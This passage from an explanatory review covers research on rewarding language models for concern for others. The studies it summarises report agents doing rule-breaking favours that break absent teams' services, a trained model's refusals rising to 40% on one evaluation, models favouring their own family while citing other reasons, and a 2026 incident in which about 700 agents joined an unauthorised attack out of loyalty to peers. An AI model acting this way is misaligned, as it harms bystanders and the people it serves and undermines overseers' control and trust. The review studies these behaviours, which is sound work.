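By these figures, people accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other assistant, yet they preferred Empower. That fits the aim of leaving decisions to the programmer. But Empower's suggestions were also shorter and fewer, and people may prefer any assistant that suggests less. Comparing Empower with an assistant that was equally brief but stopped at arbitrary points would separate the two explanations. Ellis and colleagues made such comparisons only with simulated programmers, and tested only competition-style problems.

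### A reward for beneficial traits

The most direct attempt to reward a language model for concern comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) described fifteen traits and had a language model invent realistic conversations to test them in twelve domains, including health, law and education. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer, which determined the reward.

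Three of the traits closely match what the earlier formulas reward. Power-asymmetry awareness means noticing when one party is weaker and protecting its agency and safety. Human-protective helpfulness means doing a task while preserving people's safety and dignity. Option-preserving patience includes valuing future options, though the description doesn't specify whose. Other traits, such as fairness and accepting correction, also affect people, while truthfulness and brevity have less to do with weighing anyone's interests.

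The new conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the other 95% kept their usual rewards. A comparison model had the same amount of training on ordinary data alone. The 5% share works a little like a caring coefficient, since raising it would give the new reward more influence. But every version of the experiment used 5%, so the results don't show what share would change behaviour or make the model too considerate.

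On new conversations of the same kind, the score for power-asymmetry awareness rose from 0.499 in the comparison model to 0.724. Jagadeesh and colleagues measured only seven of the fifteen traits directly, and human-protective helpfulness and option-preserving patience were not among them.

The training also had effects well outside those conversations. The model beat the comparison model on 44 of 53 evaluations, and its average advantage across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the differences were statistically significant improvements and three were significant declines. When those conversations covered only health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, including one that measured cheating on impossible coding tasks. Another model, trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness, did not improve significantly on any of ten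 representative evaluations. The improvement therefore seems to depend on the reward, not just the subject matter.

Most of these evaluations cover deception, cheating, safety and medical advice, so they are only indirect evidence about concern for other people's agency. The one on emotional reliance is more direct, because a dependent user may lose some control over her life. The model's score on it rose from 0.825 to a perfect 1.000, but its refusal rate also rose from 7% to 40%. The model became somewhat more reluctant to help in everyday conversations too, where refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Refusals don't explain all the gains, since the trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only questions that both models had answered. Because the training rewarded all fifteen traits together, the results can't show how much the traits about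 other people contributed.

The researchers also tried to undo the training. When they instructed both models to act as a bad medical adviser, the comparison model's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. They then fine-tuned the trained model to give bad medical advice. Its medical answers became much worse, but its average score on three broader alignment tests fell by only 0.10. The same fine-tuning lowered another model's score on those tests by 0.36, but that model had not gone through reinforcement learning, so the trained model's greater resilience may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the beneficial traits.

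### Favours at an absent team's expense

Most of those conversations tested how a model answers a person. *The Helpful Agent Problem* had pairs of language-model agents work in a shared codebase, where each agent could edit only its own files. To change another agent's file, an agent had to ask a reviewer. After two warm-up tasks, the reviewer stopped responding. One agent (the requester) then needed changes to the other's (the owner's) files. The owner could make those changes itself, as a favour outside the rules. Each agent earned points only for its own task, and because the roles never switched, the requester never had a chance to return the favour.

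On trap tasks, the obvious change broke a service that belonged to an absent team. For example, the requester might need to process items in batches of 1,000 when a shared setting limited batches to 100. Raising the limit would affect every service that used it, but the owner could instead add a separate setting for the requester. Every trap had a safe alternative like this. The tests that the agents could run still passed after a harmful change, so by default the agents didn't see the damage.

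Across four models, 58.8% of runs included at least one favour, and 43.7% of the favours on trap tasks harmed an absent team. That team is in the same position as the bystander in Yang and colleagues' grid worlds, where an assistant blocked or froze the bystander while helping someone else.

The researchers then tried several remedies on one model, GPT-6 Luna. One was a penalty of ten points for each test the absent teams failed, the same number the agents earned for passing a test of their own. This amounts to a caring coefficient of 1 for the absent teams, applied only to harm. The researchers stated the rule in the prompt and reported the points lost so far, but they didn't train the model on this score.

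The other remedy was to give the agents feedback without a penalty. Before each task, they read which of the absent teams' tests had failed after the previous task and which edited files had caused the failures. A more detailed version named the exact item in the file. Each row of the table covers 200 trap tasks, and the counts of harmful favours were calculated from the published percentages.

| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Share of favours that did harm | Harmful favours | Requester succeeded |
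|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 77.5% | 43.9% | 68 | 77.5% |
| Penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 34 | 70.5% |
| Feedback naming files | 82.5% | 25.5% | 42 | 83.0% |
| Feedback naming the exact cause | 87.0% | 20.7% | 36 | 83.5% |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours. The agents also did fewer favours overall, but that explains only a small part of the drop, unless they mostly declined the dangerous ones. At the old rate of harm, about 62 of the 141 favours done under the penalty would have been harmful, rather than 34. Detailed feedback resulted in almost the same number of harmful favours as the penalty, but the requester succeeded more often.

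This suggests that the agents did much of the harm through ignorance rather than indifference, because they reduced it even when they had no points at stake. But the feedback included an instruction to consider other teams' failures, so the agents weren't acting on information alone. The penalty condition also gave them information, because they could see when they had lost points. Testing a penalty without showing agents when they lost points would show the penalty's effect by itself.

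The owner also didn't behave like a reward maximiser under the penalty. Favours earned it nothing and harmful ones lost it points, so an owner maximising its score had no reason to do any, yet the owner did favours on 70.5% of tasks. Stating a reward in the instructions evidently doesn't replace a model's existing habits. Those habits vary widely between models. In the main experiment, which had no penalty, at most 1.4% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's favours on trap tasks caused harm, compared with 25% to 75% for the other three models.

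The owner also helped more often when it had more turns. In a separate test, it did favours on 86% of tasks when it had 15 turns, 43% when it had eight, and none when it had four. When it had four turns but was explicitly told to help after finishing its own work, it did favours on 87% of tasks. Four turns were therefore enough for both jobs, but without the instruction the owner put its own task first.

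### How models treat one another

Cassel and colleagues studied considerate behaviour that the models already had, without adding any reward or penalty. They define welfare regard as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm another for the other's own sake. They tested five models (Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) in seven settings, always with another model as the possible beneficiary. These were the four main ones:

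| Role | Situation | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | A subagent receives insulting comments on its code | Claude comforted it most often, and Grok almost never did |
| Coworker | Another agent can't run its jobs because the queue is full | Grok was the most willing to give up its own places |
| Peer | An agent on a shared channel is struggling with a proof | Kimi comforted it most often, and Gemini offered practical help most often |
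| Researcher | The model has to design an experiment that may be bad for another model | Claude raised the most concerns and added the most protections, and Gemini did almost nothing |

Averaged over all the settings, Claude's behaviour fitted the definition 38% of the time, and the other models' did so 27% to 32% of the time. The rates differed greatly between kinds of help. Grok, for example, gave up resources but rarely offered comfort. Taken together, Claude, Gemini and GPT comforted a subagent they were managing in 43% of cases but a struggling peer in only 14%. Cassel and colleagues suggest that managing another agent may bring a sense of responsibility for it.

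Claude and Gemini treated models of their own family better than others, while Grok treated other Groks worse. For Claude, the label mattered more than the actual model. In a test where agents needed resources, Claude gave them to GPT-5.5 in 51% of cases when it was labelled as Opus 4.8, and to Opus 4.8 in 15% of cases when it was labelled as GPT-5.5. A designer who sets separate coefficients for different agents decides which agents get more weight, but here the preference came from training, and Claude's explanations usually didn't mention it. Claude mostly cited efficiency when it shared with an agent labelled as Claude, and its focus on its own task when it kept resources from others.

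The closest counterpart to varying a caring coefficient is a test that varied the downside of helping. Claude monitored conversations between agents and could step in when one agent was abusing another. Its instructions stated how many other conversations, from 0 to 200, would go unreviewed if it stepped in. Claude always stepped in when the number was below three, and did so less often as the number rose. These results come from the three conversations, out of six, in which this number affected whether Claude stepped in.

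A model that stops helping when the sacrifice becomes too large behaves as if it gave the other's interests a finite weight. But in the monitoring test, the sacrifice fell mainly on agents in the unreviewed conversations, who might also need protection. The test therefore shows how Claude weighs one agent against many, whereas a caring coefficient describes how an agent weighs others against its own task. In a test closer to that, Claude had to choose between continuing its own task and abandoning it to help a peer whose message expressed one of five levels of distress. It kept working when the distress was moderate or less, and was very likely to help when it was high. This change resembles the jumps in Craft World, although those occurred as the coefficient rose, not as the apparent need did. Neither test yields a coefficient, because nobody knows how many points a peer's distress is worth.

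The two tests also don't show a model's motive. With the reward formulas, the designer knows why the robot closes the fridge, because she wrote the term that makes closing it worthwhile. A language model might comfort a peer out of concern, because people do so in the text it learned from, or because training for helpfulness carried over to other agents. It might add protections to an experiment because of a general aversion to anything that looks like harm. Cassel and colleagues therefore describe what they measured as apparent welfare regard. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and it may behave better when it suspects a test.

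It is also uncertain whether the recipients have any welfare to protect. Some researchers think that language models or their successors could be conscious, or could have interests for other reasons. Others argue that consciousness probably depends on being a living organism. The tests assume that what is good for people, such as kind words or a way out of a distressing task, would be good for a model. Across 66 models of different sizes, Claude expressed more concern about experiments on the larger ones, where the apparent stakes were higher.

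Regard for other models can also conflict with human oversight. Cassel and colleagues point out that an agent that sees shutdown or monitoring as harmful to another agent may have a motive to protect that agent. They mention a 2026 incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents joined an unauthorised attack on the company Hugging Face. Investigators found that agents joined because of a general inclination to help their peers, but it's unclear whether the agents cared about one another's welfare or treated the whole group as a single self.
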